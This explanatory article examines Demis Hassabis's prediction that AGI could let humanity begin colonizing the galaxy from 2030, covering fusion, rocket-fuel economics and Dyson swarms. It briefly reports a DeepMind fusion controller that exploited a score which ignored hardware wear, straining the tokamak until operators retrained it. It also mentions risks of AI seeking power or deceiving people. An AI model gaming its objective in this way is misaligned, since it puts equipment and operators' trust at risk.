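# Demis Hassabis's claim that AGI will let humans colonize the galaxy from 2030

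## What Hassabis said about the galaxy and 2030

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher. He co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. On 4 June 2025 the magazine WIRED published an interview in which he told the journalist Steven Levy that, if artificial general intelligence goes well, people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". He added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030."

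Companies define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. Hassabis uses the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and he wants it mainly as a tool for science. He expects it to cure diseases and find new sources of energy, and he expects cheap energy to open up space and eventually the galaxy. He has talked about the galaxy for years without much notice, and this claim made news because of the 2030 date.

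Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he made the remark. On 5 August 2026 he announced on X that he was becoming chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, with Koray Kavukcuoglu taking over the running of the laboratory (Hassabis, 2026). The post mentions long-term strategy, scientific breakthroughs and curing disease, but not space. In the interviews since June 2025 where he again discussed reaching the stars, he gave dates later than 2030 or no date.

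### The answer and its conditions

The remark is hard to interpret largely because of the order of the sentences around it, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV printed in sequence in *Google DeepMind CEO Predicts AI-Powered Humanity Will 'Colonise The Galaxy' Starting 2030*. Hassabis first said that "if everything goes well", the world should be in an era of "radical abundance". He then said that AGI could cure terrible diseases, lengthen healthy life and find new energy sources. He added a second condition, "if that all happens", before describing an era of "maximum human flourishing" in which humans travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy. He gave the 2030 date last, in a separate sentence.

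For Hassabis's prediction to come true, somebody has to build AGI, it has to turn out well, it has to solve the problems on his list, and people then have to turn the solutions into ships and settlements. He gave one date for all this and did not say which step it referred to.

Hassabis calls disease and energy "root-node problems", meaning scientific problems whose solution opens up many others. The term comes from tree diagrams, where all the branches grow from the root node. His example, in an interview with Cleo Abram for her programme Huge Conversations, is AlphaFold. Biologists used to spend years working out the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of about 200 million, nearly all the proteins known to science, so a researcher who studies malaria or wheat can now start from the structure. He also counts nuclear fusion and room-temperature superconductors as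 root-node problems.

"Radical abundance" is Hassabis's name for an economy in which energy, materials and other resources are no longer scarce. He explained it to Billy Perrigo of TIME in an interview of 27 April 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). If energy costs almost nothing, he argued, then fresh water and rocket fuel cost very little too, and the economy stops being zero-sum, so one side can gain without another losing. Perrigo objected that this does nothing about inequality, since somebody will own the mined asteroids. Hassabis granted that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it. In the WIRED interview, Levy also objected that the Western world already has enormous abundance and does not share it fairly. In *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, an article for the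 technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2025) reports that Hassabis admitted humans have not been good at collaborating, and said that natural habitats are being destroyed partly because people will not make sacrifices.

Hassabis's condition "if everything goes well" includes this question of sharing, but a larger part of it is the danger from AI itself. He described two risks to Perrigo. People with bad intentions may use the technology to do harm, and the systems may become hard to control as they act more independently. He thinks the good future follows if the world handles both, but he declined to say how likely that is. Well-known experts disagree about the risk that AI systems will seek power or deceive people, and he took their disagreement as a sign that nobody knows enough to give that risk a probability. By his own account, his forecast for 2030 holds only if AI goes well, so the forecast's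 probability is also unknown.

### AGI first, then the building

Around the time of the WIRED interview, Wilkins reports, Hassabis gave AGI a "50 percent chance" of arriving within the next five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035 if counted from 2025. He defines AGI strictly. He told Perrigo that others had watered the term down, some of them to raise money, and he proposed testing whether a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. The system would also have to think of a conjecture worth proving, not just prove a famous one.

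2030 looks very early given those odds. If the chance of AGI reaches one half between 2030 and 2035, the chance of having it by 2030 is one half at most, and probably less. After that, the disease and energy problems still have to be solved, and the conditions about safety and sharing have to hold. So on Hassabis's own figures, "that will begin to happen in 2030" is probably wrong as a flat prediction. It makes more sense as a description of the favourable case, in which AGI arrives at the near end of his range and everything else follows quickly.

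Physical construction adds more time. In the same conversation with Perrigo, Hassabis mentioned mining asteroids for new materials and said in passing that the infrastructure would take decades to build. Decades means at least two, so if construction waits for AGI in 2030 to 2035, it would finish in 2050 to 2055 at the earliest. Even if it had started the day he spoke, it would take until at least 2045. Asteroid mining, which takes place within the Solar System, is also a far smaller undertaking than a voyage to another star.

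That interview also contains one of his most optimistic dates. He told Perrigo that the optimistic view is that humanity will be "traveling the stars" in ten years, which is inconsistent with taking decades to reach the asteroids. Most likely, he meant the round numbers to convey a general direction, not a schedule.

### How far away the stars are

A claim about space can be modest or extravagant depending on how far away the destination is. Astronomers measure the larger distances in light-years. A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres.

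| Destination | Distance | Travel time for light |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, where space stations fly | about 400 km | about a thousandth of a second |
| The Moon | about 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | about 55 million to 400 million km, depending on where the planets are | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.24 light-years, or about 40 trillion km | 4.24 years |
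| From one side of the Milky Way galaxy to the other | about 100,000 light-years | about 100,000 years |

In a scale model with the Moon one metre from the Earth, about the farthest people have travelled, a space station circles a millimetre above the ground. Mars, at its nearest, is about 140 metres away. Proxima Centauri is more than 100,000 kilometres away, or two and a half times around the real Earth.

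Travel between planets is therefore very different from travel between stars, and Hassabis was talking about the second. Colonizing a place, in the ordinary sense, also means more than visiting it or keeping a staffed base there. It means that people live there permanently and raise children. The Sun is roughly 26,000 light-years from the centre of the galaxy, and a ship moving at the speed of light would need about 75,000 years to reach the far side. People now living could at most see the colonization of the galaxy begin.

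Wilkins used these distances to argue against the claim. Even if the industry built AGI within a year, Wilkins wrote, and the AGI at once invented a ship that flew at the speed of light, and the ship left immediately, four years would remain before 2030, and Proxima Centauri is more than four light-years away. The arithmetic is right, so people could not reach another star by 2030. But Hassabis had said "begin", and an expedition begins when it departs. The distances do rule out a loose reading of the claim in which the stars are simply the next stop after the Moon and Mars.

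### What would begin in 2030

There are three things Hassabis could have meant by "that will begin to happen".

Hassabis may have meant that colonization itself would begin in 2030 or soon after, with the first people setting out for another star. Most headline writers read it this way, and the grammar gives them some support, since travelling and colonizing are the last things he mentioned before the word "that", and "begin to happen" is a more natural phrase for events than for an era. Almost everything else he has said about timing counts against this reading, including the decades he allows for mining asteroids.

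A more charitable interpretation is that he meant early steps, such as cheaper launches or a Moon base, which might one day lead to the stars. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that unlimited fuel and Elon Musk's self-landing rockets could provide something like a bus service to space, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. But he mentioned neither launches nor bases in his WIRED answer. This interpretation would also make the prediction almost impossible to get wrong, because companies and governments were already launching rockets and planning Moon bases in 2025, with or without AGI.

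The remaining possibility is that the era begins in 2030. In the sentence before the date, Hassabis's main statement is that "it should be an era of maximum human flourishing", and the stars and the galaxy come in a clause describing that era. An era can begin long before all its typical features appear. People who say the age of flight began in 1903 don't mean that airliners existed then. The first reporters to pick up the interview also understood him this way in the body of their articles, regardless of the headlines. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* for the business magazine Fortune, wrote that the "golden era" was five years off, as did NDTV.

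His other statements about 2030 fit this interpretation best. In July 2025, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that within about five years, or by about 2030, AI systems would be able to give material help with energy problems such as better solar materials and batteries. In May 2026, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he thought AGI could arrive in four years, which is also 2030, or even sooner. When Hassabis names this year elsewhere, or a span that ends in it, he is talking about the arrival of powerful AI. It seems most likely that he was doing so with Levy too, and that the date became attached to galactic colonization because the galaxy was mentioned just before it.

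This is an inference, because Hassabis has not explained the sentence in any of these interviews. If the inference is right, the WIRED answer gives a date only for the start of an era in which interstellar travel might become possible, and even that date is at the early end of what he thought likely.

### The same vision with other dates

Hassabis has described this future many times, and the versions differ in ways that help to show how firmly he holds each part.

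Hassabis made his broadest and least specific remarks to Fridman. He spoke of Carl Sagan's idea of "waking up the universe", of carrying consciousness to places that have none, and said that human civilization would do it "in the full sense of time", provided that people get AI right. Just before this, Fridman had asked how surprised he would be if humanity had passed type one on the Kardashev scale a hundred years from now. The scale ranks civilizations by the energy they command, and a type one civilization uses about as much as its whole planet receives from its star. Hassabis said he would not be that surprised. That reply is cautious compared with what he had told WIRED a few weeks earlier about 2030. Humanity would presumably reach type one before it settled the galaxy, or early in the process, and he treated a century as a reasonable time to allow for reaching it.

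At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked Hassabis for his boldest prediction. His answer, in the transcript published on 11 February as Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), gives a clearer sequence than his WIRED answer. "Done right", he said, AI will have brought a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with medicine transformed and some way found out of the energy crisis. "And then" comes radical abundance, in which people use the new energy sources to travel the stars. The 10 to 15 years, which end between 2036 and 2041, therefore apply to the golden era, and he gave no date for the star travel that follows. This timeline is slower than one in which the golden era begins in 2030, but it does not flatly contradict it, since he said that "we'll be in" the era after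 10 to 15 years, and it might have started earlier.

Hassabis gave an even slower timeline in an April 2026 interview with Huge Conversations. Abram asked him for the plot of a science fiction film in which he succeeds. He described fusion, fuel made from seawater, mined asteroids and Dyson spheres, and called such things "very plausible in the next 50 years". A Dyson sphere, in the form that engineers take seriously, is a swarm of solar collectors around a star, numerous enough to capture much of its output. Hassabis suggested using the planet Mercury as the building material. He was saying that these things could well happen by 2076, which is a weaker claim than predicting that they will.

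In another interview, a video about the year 2050 that circulated in June 2026, Hassabis said that by 2050 he ought to be giving the interview on one of Jupiter's moons while people build Dyson spheres, and that the era of going to the stars "should be starting by 2050". The recording probably dates from May 2025. Hassabis spoke the day after the opening of Google I/O, the company's developer conference, which is held in May, and the interviewer introduces him as a Nobel laureate "as of last year". He won the prize in 2024. The recording could be from May 2026 if the interviewer misspoke. If 2025 is right, Hassabis gave the 2050 date in the video and the 2030 date in WIRED within a few weeks of each other.

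| Date | Interview | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TIME, with Perrigo | People travelling the stars, on "the optimistic view" | Ten years on, so about 2035 |
| Probably May 2025 | Video about 2050 | The era of going to the stars starts | By 2050 |
| June 2025 | WIRED, as quoted by NDTV | An era in which people travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy | Begins in 2030 |
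| July 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast | Human civilization spreads consciousness through the universe | "In the full sense of time" |
| January 2026, published in February | Fortune | A golden era of discovery, and star travel after it | Golden era by 2036 to 2041; no date for the stars |
| April 2026 | Huge Conversations | Asteroid mining and Dyson spheres become very plausible | Within 50 years, so by about 2076 |

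The earliest of Hassabis's dates is 2030. The next, 2035, is labelled optimistic, and the rest are decades away or have no number. These differences don't show a steady retreat, because he was answering different questions and dating different things. His condition hardly changes, and every time AI has to be done right, safely or responsibly.

Hassabis spoke of colonizing the galaxy only in WIRED. Elsewhere he said people would "travel" the stars, "explore" the galaxy or bring consciousness to it. The last phrase leaves open whether the travellers would have human bodies.

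### From the interview to the headlines

Two days after the WIRED interview appeared, Fortune ran Burleigh's article under a headline in which Hassabis "predicts we'll 'colonize the galaxy' in 2030". The headline omits the condition and the word "begin". It also gives "just 5 years" for AI to rival humans, although the article gives his range as five to ten. A caption under his photograph stated that 2030 "will be" the era of flourishing. Burleigh quoted "if everything goes well" near the top of the story, but put the second condition, "if that all happens", after a passage about work in which Hassabis says AI tools will make people "a little bit superhuman". A reader would naturally take "that all" to mean better tools at the office, but in the interview's original order it means cured diseases and new energy.

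Futurism followed on 10 June with a headline that had the colonizing "Starting in Five Years", which kept the idea of a beginning but again omitted the condition. Wilkins introduced the quotation with "If this comes to pass", where "this" is the arrival of AGI. Because the article left out the cures and energy sources in the middle of the answer, Hassabis seems to say that AGI leads directly to colonizing the galaxy. Wilkins then called the prediction hype. NDTV gave the whole answer in order, but its headline announced the colonization from 2030 without any "if".

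Hassabis's answer, with its conditions, describes what success would look like, so a reader can still ask how likely success is. Dropping the conditions turns it into a strange prediction with a fixed date. The editors did not make up the year or the galaxy, though. Hassabis mentioned them in neighbouring sentences, and a headline has room for little more.

Coverage of the January 2026 interview changed his claims in a similar but milder way. Fortune's news story, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026), left the stars out of the headline and said that AI would "eventually" allow people to travel to them, which is faithful to the transcript. But it started its quotation about the golden era just after the words "done right", and it ended by suggesting that the stars may soon be within reach if his "15-year timeline" holds. Hassabis had applied the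 15 years to the golden era and had given no timeline for reaching the stars.

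## Hassabis's case: AGI makes energy cheap, and cheap energy opens space

Hassabis gave the fullest account of his reasoning on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025, when Fridman asked him what the world's main source of energy would be in 20 to 40 years. He said he would bet on solar power and nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. AI would help by controlling the hot gas inside a fusion reactor, designing the reactor, and finding better materials for solar panels and batteries. He expects energy to become clean and "almost free or perhaps free".

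Hassabis argues that cheap energy would then open up space travel. Electricity can split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen, which burn together as rocket fuel, so cheap electricity would make the supply of fuel unlimited. Reusable rockets would fly as routinely as buses, which would let people mine asteroids. Once materials were no longer scarce, people would go on to the stars.

The argument is stronger than its conclusion suggests, because physics permits every step as far as the asteroids. Hydrogen and oxygen have powered rockets since the 1960s, SpaceX routinely lands and reuses its boosters, and asteroids contain metals and water. Using asteroid material to build in space also avoids having to launch that material from Earth. Only the last step, travel to other stars, needs a new kind of engine, because a chemical rocket would take tens of thousands of years to reach the nearest one.

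But this argument works only if each step removes most of the obstacles to the next. Free electricity would transform aluminium smelting, where electricity is the main cost, but it would do little for a business whose main cost is building rockets. Hassabis didn't quantify the steps when he spoke to Fridman, though his argument depends heavily on how large each effect is.

### AlphaFold as evidence

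When Hassabis looked for investors in 2010, his business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He recalled the plan and the investors' confusion in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. AlphaFold is his best evidence that the second step can work.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. According to Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an average protein could in principle take about 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, and a computer checking them one at a time would need longer than the age of the universe. Biologists had measured about 150,000 structures over several decades. AlphaFold learned from these which shapes are plausible for a given chain, so it has to search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities and takes seconds per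 protein. Hassabis said at Stanford that most people had thought a solution was at least 10 or 20 years away, because 150,000 examples is very little data for machine learning. DeepMind gave the predicted structures away, and about three million researchers now use AlphaFold.

Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for three things in a problem before he tries AI on it: an enormous number of possible solutions, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success.

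Part of fusion, another of his root-node problems, fits this description very well. Reactor operators have to choose among countless combinations of magnet currents, heating and fuel supply. Simulators can generate data, and fusion power is easy to measure. So AlphaFold is decent evidence that AI can become very good at running a reactor.

AlphaFold is much weaker evidence about the price of electricity. It produces information, which costs almost nothing to copy, so DeepMind could solve the problem once and share the answer with everybody. A company that has built one working fusion plant still needs steel and superconductors to build the second. Biologists also knew that the folding problem had an answer, because proteins fold in the body within milliseconds. The Sun shows that fusion works, but it holds its gas together with its own gravity, and nobody has yet shown that a power plant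 can hold the gas together cheaply by other means. AlphaFold also had 150,000 measured examples of what it was predicting, whereas no magnetic reactor has ever released more fusion energy than it took to heat the gas, so simulators of a reactor that does have to extrapolate.

Hassabis could fairly reply that AlphaFold is a narrow program and that he is forecasting what a general one will do. An AGI could work on the magnets, the factory and the supply chain as well as the plasma. That may be right, but then AlphaFold's success with proteins gives little reason to believe it.

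### AI and fusion power in late 2026

Most of DeepMind's fusion work concerns the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from its atoms. The plasma in a tokamak has to stay above 100 million degrees Celsius without damaging the walls, and it can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second.

DeepMind began with controlling the magnets. In work published in 2022 with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, its researchers trained a program in a simulator by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score to maximize. The program then ran the magnets of a real tokamak and held the plasma in several complicated shapes. It also found a control strategy that worked but strained the machine, since the score did not include wear on the hardware. As a researcher recounts in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the tokamak's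 operators asked the team not to use that strategy again because they feared something would break. The team removed the program's control of the auxiliary coils and retrained it.

In October 2025 DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts company building a tokamak called SPARC. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes three projects. CFS uses DeepMind's plasma simulator, TORAX, to run millions of virtual experiments before it switches on the real machine. Search programs look for the settings that give the most fusion power within the machine's limits. DeepMind is also training a program to move the exhaust heat around so that it doesn't burn one spot on the wall. A manager at CFS credited TORAX with saving the company countless hours. Google has invested in CFS and agreed to buy electricity from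 it, so neither partner is disinterested, but the claim is modest and easy to believe. AI saves time in planning the experiments and may make them more productive.

Other groups have had similar results. Researchers in Princeton tested a control system called PACMAN in five experiments on a working fusion machine. PACMAN reads the sensors and responds in about 20 milliseconds, while an attentive human operator needs seconds, according to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*.

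AI has moved even faster in the mathematics of plasma. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad argued that, apart from some special symmetrical arrangements, a magnetic field cannot hold a ring of plasma in a smooth, steady balance. This matters for the stellarator, a rival to the tokamak whose plasma ring is twisted and less symmetrical. In September, Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026) proved Grad wrong in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*. They planned the proof themselves, had AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic fill in the technical details, and checked the result with the proof-checking program Lean. The physicist Matt Landreman then found counterexamples simple enough to write down as formulas. In October, Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google DeepMind, reported in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* that they had given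 Landreman's paper to a team of Gemini 4 agents and had promising, less symmetrical versions within hours.

In *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*, Udinmwen (2026) told TechRadar's readers that humans had stalled for 59 years until AI found a way to this last result in a few hours. That gives Gemini too much credit, since Grad's conjecture had already been disproved the month before. The new formulas are useful mainly for testing the software engineers use to design stellarators, because a programmer can compare the software's output with an exact answer. SPARC is not a stellarator, and the formulas don't bring a power plant much closer.

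SPARC's own progress depends on assembly. Its target is a Q above 1, where Q is the fusion power divided by the power used to heat the plasma. Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers, has achieved this. CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so the machine could fall short of its design and still exceed 1. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the company's own account, quotes its chief scientist as saying that early reviewers trusted the plasma physics and doubted only that CFS could build the magnets. CFS proved the main magnet design with a prototype in 2021, four years before it announced the partnership with DeepMind, and by August 2026 it had tested 13 of the 18 main magnets. The biggest doubt was therefore about manufacturing, and years of building and testing removed most of it.

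The schedule has slipped a little. In October 2025 CFS planned to have SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026) reported in February that the machine was about 70 percent complete and would start in 2027. By the end of July it was about 80 percent complete, and the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, had no new date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. Shankland wrote in August that it would start "in coming months". The latest report, Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*, from late October, again gives 2027. If the company needed half a year for ten percentage points, the remaining twenty would take until about the middle of 2027, but this estimate is rough because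 the percentages are rounded. The first runs will only produce a plasma, and the attempt at Q above 1 comes later.

SPARC will not generate electricity, but CFS plans to build a plant in Virginia, called ARC, that will. It expects to connect ARC to the grid in the early 2030s. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) calculates that ARC will turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of net electricity, less than a thousandth of average US electricity use. If everything goes to plan, fusion will start supplying electricity on a small scale a few years after Hassabis's 2030, and AI will have been one of several tools that helped.

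### Would fusion power be nearly free?

Fusion fuel is already cheap. Water contains one ingredient, a form of hydrogen called deuterium, and fusion plants could breed the other from lithium. But Britain's atomic energy agency expects the first plants to be very expensive, mainly because of the magnets and the reactor structure, according to *Čínské umělé slunce BEST je smontované z poloviny*, a Centrum.cz article about China's BEST tokamak. Neutrons from the reaction also damage the inner parts, which operators have to replace. The same article puts widespread commercial use perhaps several decades away.

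If a 400-megawatt plant costs $3 billion and runs 90 percent of the time for 30 years, it will generate about 95 million megawatt-hours. Construction alone would then add about $32 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, before interest, repairs and wages. Wholesale electricity often sells for around $50. To cut the construction cost to $5 per megawatt-hour, which would be closer to "nearly free," CFS or a competitor would have to build the whole plant for less than half a billion dollars.

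Solar power has the same cost structure. Sunlight is free, but panels and land cost money, as do batteries and transmission, which Hassabis pointed out to Fridman. Energy can therefore become nearly free only if construction does too. An AGI might achieve that with robots that build power plants, but this is a much larger assumption than better control of a plasma.

### The price of rocket fuel from seawater

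Engineers can easily estimate how much cheaper a rocket launch would be if energy were free, because they know how much electricity it takes to make propellant by splitting water.

Hydrogen engines burn about six kilograms of oxygen for every kilogram of hydrogen, so 1,000 tonnes of propellant contains about 143 tonnes of hydrogen. Making a kilogram of hydrogen from water takes about 50 kilowatt-hours, so the whole load takes roughly 7 gigawatt-hours, which costs about $350,000 at $50 per megawatt-hour. The oxygen needs no extra electricity, since the same process releases eight kilograms of it per kilogram of hydrogen, more than the engines use. Removing the salt from the seawater first costs very little. Liquefying the gases takes about 2 more gigawatt-hours, or another $100,000.

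The core stage of NASA's Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, carries about a thousand tonnes of propellant. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of these rockets costs $2.2 billion to produce, so the propellant would be about 0.02% of that cost. A commercial rocket is a fairer comparison. SpaceX advertises a Falcon 9 launch for about $70 million, or roughly $4,000 per kilogram if the rocket flies full and its booster lands. If SpaceX saved the full price of a thousand tonnes of propellant, about twice what a Falcon 9 holds, and passed on the whole saving, the launch price would fall to about $69.5 million.

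Fuel supply isn't a constraint either. The world generates about a gigawatt-hour of electricity every second, so nine seconds' worth would make enough fuel to fill the tanks. Hassabis is right that cheap energy would make rocket fuel unlimited, but the supply is already practically unlimited for today's rockets.

Building the rocket also takes energy, but not much. An empty Falcon 9 weighs about 30 tonnes and consists largely of aluminium alloy. Smelting 30 tonnes of aluminium takes about 450 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs less than $25,000. The rest of the money spent on a rocket pays for engineers, technicians, machinery, testing and launch sites.

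The rocket most likely to provide Hassabis's bus service also doesn't burn the fuel he described. Falcon 9 burns kerosene, and Starship, the much larger vehicle that SpaceX designed for complete reuse, burns methane. Liquid methane is about six times as dense as liquid hydrogen and not nearly as cold, so it needs smaller and simpler tanks. Free electricity could still help, because a chemical plant could use it to make hydrogen and then combine the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make methane. Starship and its booster together hold about 5,000 tonnes of propellant, of which about 1,100 tonnes is methane. Making the hydrogen for that much methane would take about 27 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $1.4 million at $50 per megawatt-hour, and the plant would also have to capture the carbon dioxide. Natural gas usually costs less than that, but synthetic methane would be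 cheaper if energy were free.

### When fuel starts to matter

In Hassabis's defense, his argument relies on rockets that land themselves as well as on cheap fuel. Reusing a rocket spreads the cost of building it over many flights, so fuel becomes a larger share of the cost of each one. Fuel is often a quarter or more of the cost of flying an airliner because the airline reuses the aircraft.

Suppose a fully reusable rocket costs $100 million to build, and each flight needs $1 million of fuel and $1 million of servicing and ground work. These are round numbers for illustration. The cost of a flight then depends mostly on how many times the rocket flies:

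| Flights per rocket | Cost per flight | Fuel's share | Cost per flight if fuel is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $102 million | 1% | $101 million |
| 10 | $12 million | 8% | $11 million |
| 100 | $3 million | 33% | $2 million |
| 1,000 | $2.1 million | 48% | $1.1 million |

Musk similarly estimated in 2019 that a Starship flight might eventually cost $2 million, including $900,000 for fuel. At such prices, free energy could cut the cost of reaching orbit by a third or a half. Fuel matters even more beyond low orbit, because a Starship bound for the Moon or Mars has to refill from several tankers, each of which burns a full load of its own.

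So the reply is correct, but most of the savings come from reuse. In the table, flying a rocket 100 times instead of once saves $99 million per flight, and free fuel then saves another $1 million. Engineers can pursue reuse without fusion or AGI, and SpaceX has been doing so for more than a decade. Its Falcon 9 is only partly reusable, because the upper stage is still thrown away after each launch. In 2020 Musk put the company's own cost for a Falcon 9 flight with a used booster at about $15 million, including about $10 million for the new upper stage. AGI would do more to make launches cheap by helping engineers build heat shields and engines that survive hundreds of flights than by lowering the price of hydrogen.

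Asteroid mining, the next step, depends even less on the price of energy on Earth. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission took seven years and cost roughly $1 billion to bring back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023. Cheap launches would help a mining company a lot, but it would still have to invent machines that can dig and refine material in almost no gravity and repair themselves, because nobody would be there to fix them. AI might well contribute more to this step than to any other, since radio signals take minutes to arrive and the machines would have to make their own decisions.

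### Sagan and Banks

Hassabis told Manyika that the big questions about reality and consciousness had "haunted" him since childhood, and he wanted to build AI partly as a tool for answering them. He also gave Fridman a more practical reason for wanting this future. He hopes that plentiful energy and materials will spare people many choices like the one between keeping a forest for tigers and letting the villagers next to it use the land.

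Hassabis takes his reason for going as far as the stars from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that people are made of material from the stars and are a way for the universe to know itself. Hassabis's hope of "waking up the universe" makes most sense if minds are very rare. He told Manyika that the human brain is the only proof so far, "perhaps in the universe", that general intelligence is possible. If he is right, most of the galaxy will stay empty of thought unless somebody from Earth goes there, which is a far more important reason for space travel than a supply of metals.

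Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he had probably read too much science fiction as a teenager. He has singled out the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, author of the Culture series, for imagining a good future with advanced AI. The Culture is a civilization with faster-than-light ships that has spread across the galaxy, and its people have everything they need and no use for money. Radical abundance and maximum human flourishing would describe it well. But it differs from Hassabis's usual account of AI as a tool for scientists, because superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture's ships and habitats, and the humans mostly live in them as contented passengers.

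## The case that superintelligence could spread machines through space quickly

Some researchers argue that if AI systems could do the research and also run the factories, the supply of human workers would stop limiting industry, and machines could spread through the Solar System within decades and then leave for the stars. Many of these researchers are thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes one of the boldest versions, from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts work.

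The argument has two parts, worked out by different people. In 2013, two researchers in Oxford calculated how machines could collect enough power in space to launch probes to other galaxies, but they did not estimate how soon this could start. Since 2025, a few others have estimated how fast an economy of robots could grow on Earth. Those robots would have to supply the machinery that the Oxford researchers assumed would be available.

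### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such an old and large universe. If humans could colonize other galaxies with modest effort, aliens from millions of galaxies could have reached Earth by now, which makes their absence even stranger.

Their method is exploratory engineering, which means designing things that known physics allows but that nobody can build yet. They assume that people will eventually copy or control whatever nature can do, which would make AI and self-replicating machines possible, and that people will be able to automate any possible task. They expected such technology "over the next few millennia", so the short times in the paper start only once it exists, possibly after a very long wait.

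The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers. Factories turn half of the material into mirrors and engines, which orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury so the machines can dig faster. The result is a Dyson swarm at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere of that radius, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, which is the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick and much more than a mirror needs.

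Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that turning rock into a working collector takes five years. On these assumptions, the machines use up Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

The five years are a delay, and the collector area doubles in much less time. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so under the paper's energy budget a collector takes less than three days to gather as much energy as was spent on it. In five years, one square kilometre of panels can therefore supply the energy for more than 600 others. Growing from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes about 55 doublings, which over 31 years means one every seven months.

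Because there is so much energy to spare, even a large error in the energy budget has a limited effect on the timeline. If each square metre of collector took a hundred times as much energy to make, the same calculation gives roughly 125 years instead of 31. This supports Armstrong's claim in his 2018 talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, that the details hardly matter if collectors can power the machines that make more collectors. He called completing this loop "the main assumption". Without it, nobody could take Mercury apart in any reasonable time. He also guessed that the whole world, if it wanted to, could put the first square kilometre of panels on Mercury in about 15 years.

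Heat is a bigger obstacle to the 31-year timeline than energy. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules. If the machines did that in four years and produced waste heat equal to only a tenth of that energy, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 4,000 °C to radiate the heat away, well above iron's boiling point of about 2,900 °C. To keep the ground below iron's melting point, the lifting would have to take more than a century. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the core as a concern but don't calculate it, and their energy budget allows for far more waste than a tenth. However, factories in orbit could take over much of the work that produces heat.

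This makes no difference to the Fermi paradox, because a thousand years is tiny compared with the age of the galaxy, but it matters to anybody who cites the paper to show that a Dyson swarm would take decades. The builders could stop early, since one percent of Mercury would still make one percent of the swarm. They could also use much thinner mirrors. According to *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), the lightest possible swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would weigh about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> kilograms, less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass, and sunlight would blow away anything thinner. Armstrong suggested a large asteroid as the source of material. The physicist Freeman Dyson's 1960 version needed about the mass of Jupiter, so estimates of the mass required differ by a factor of about ten million.

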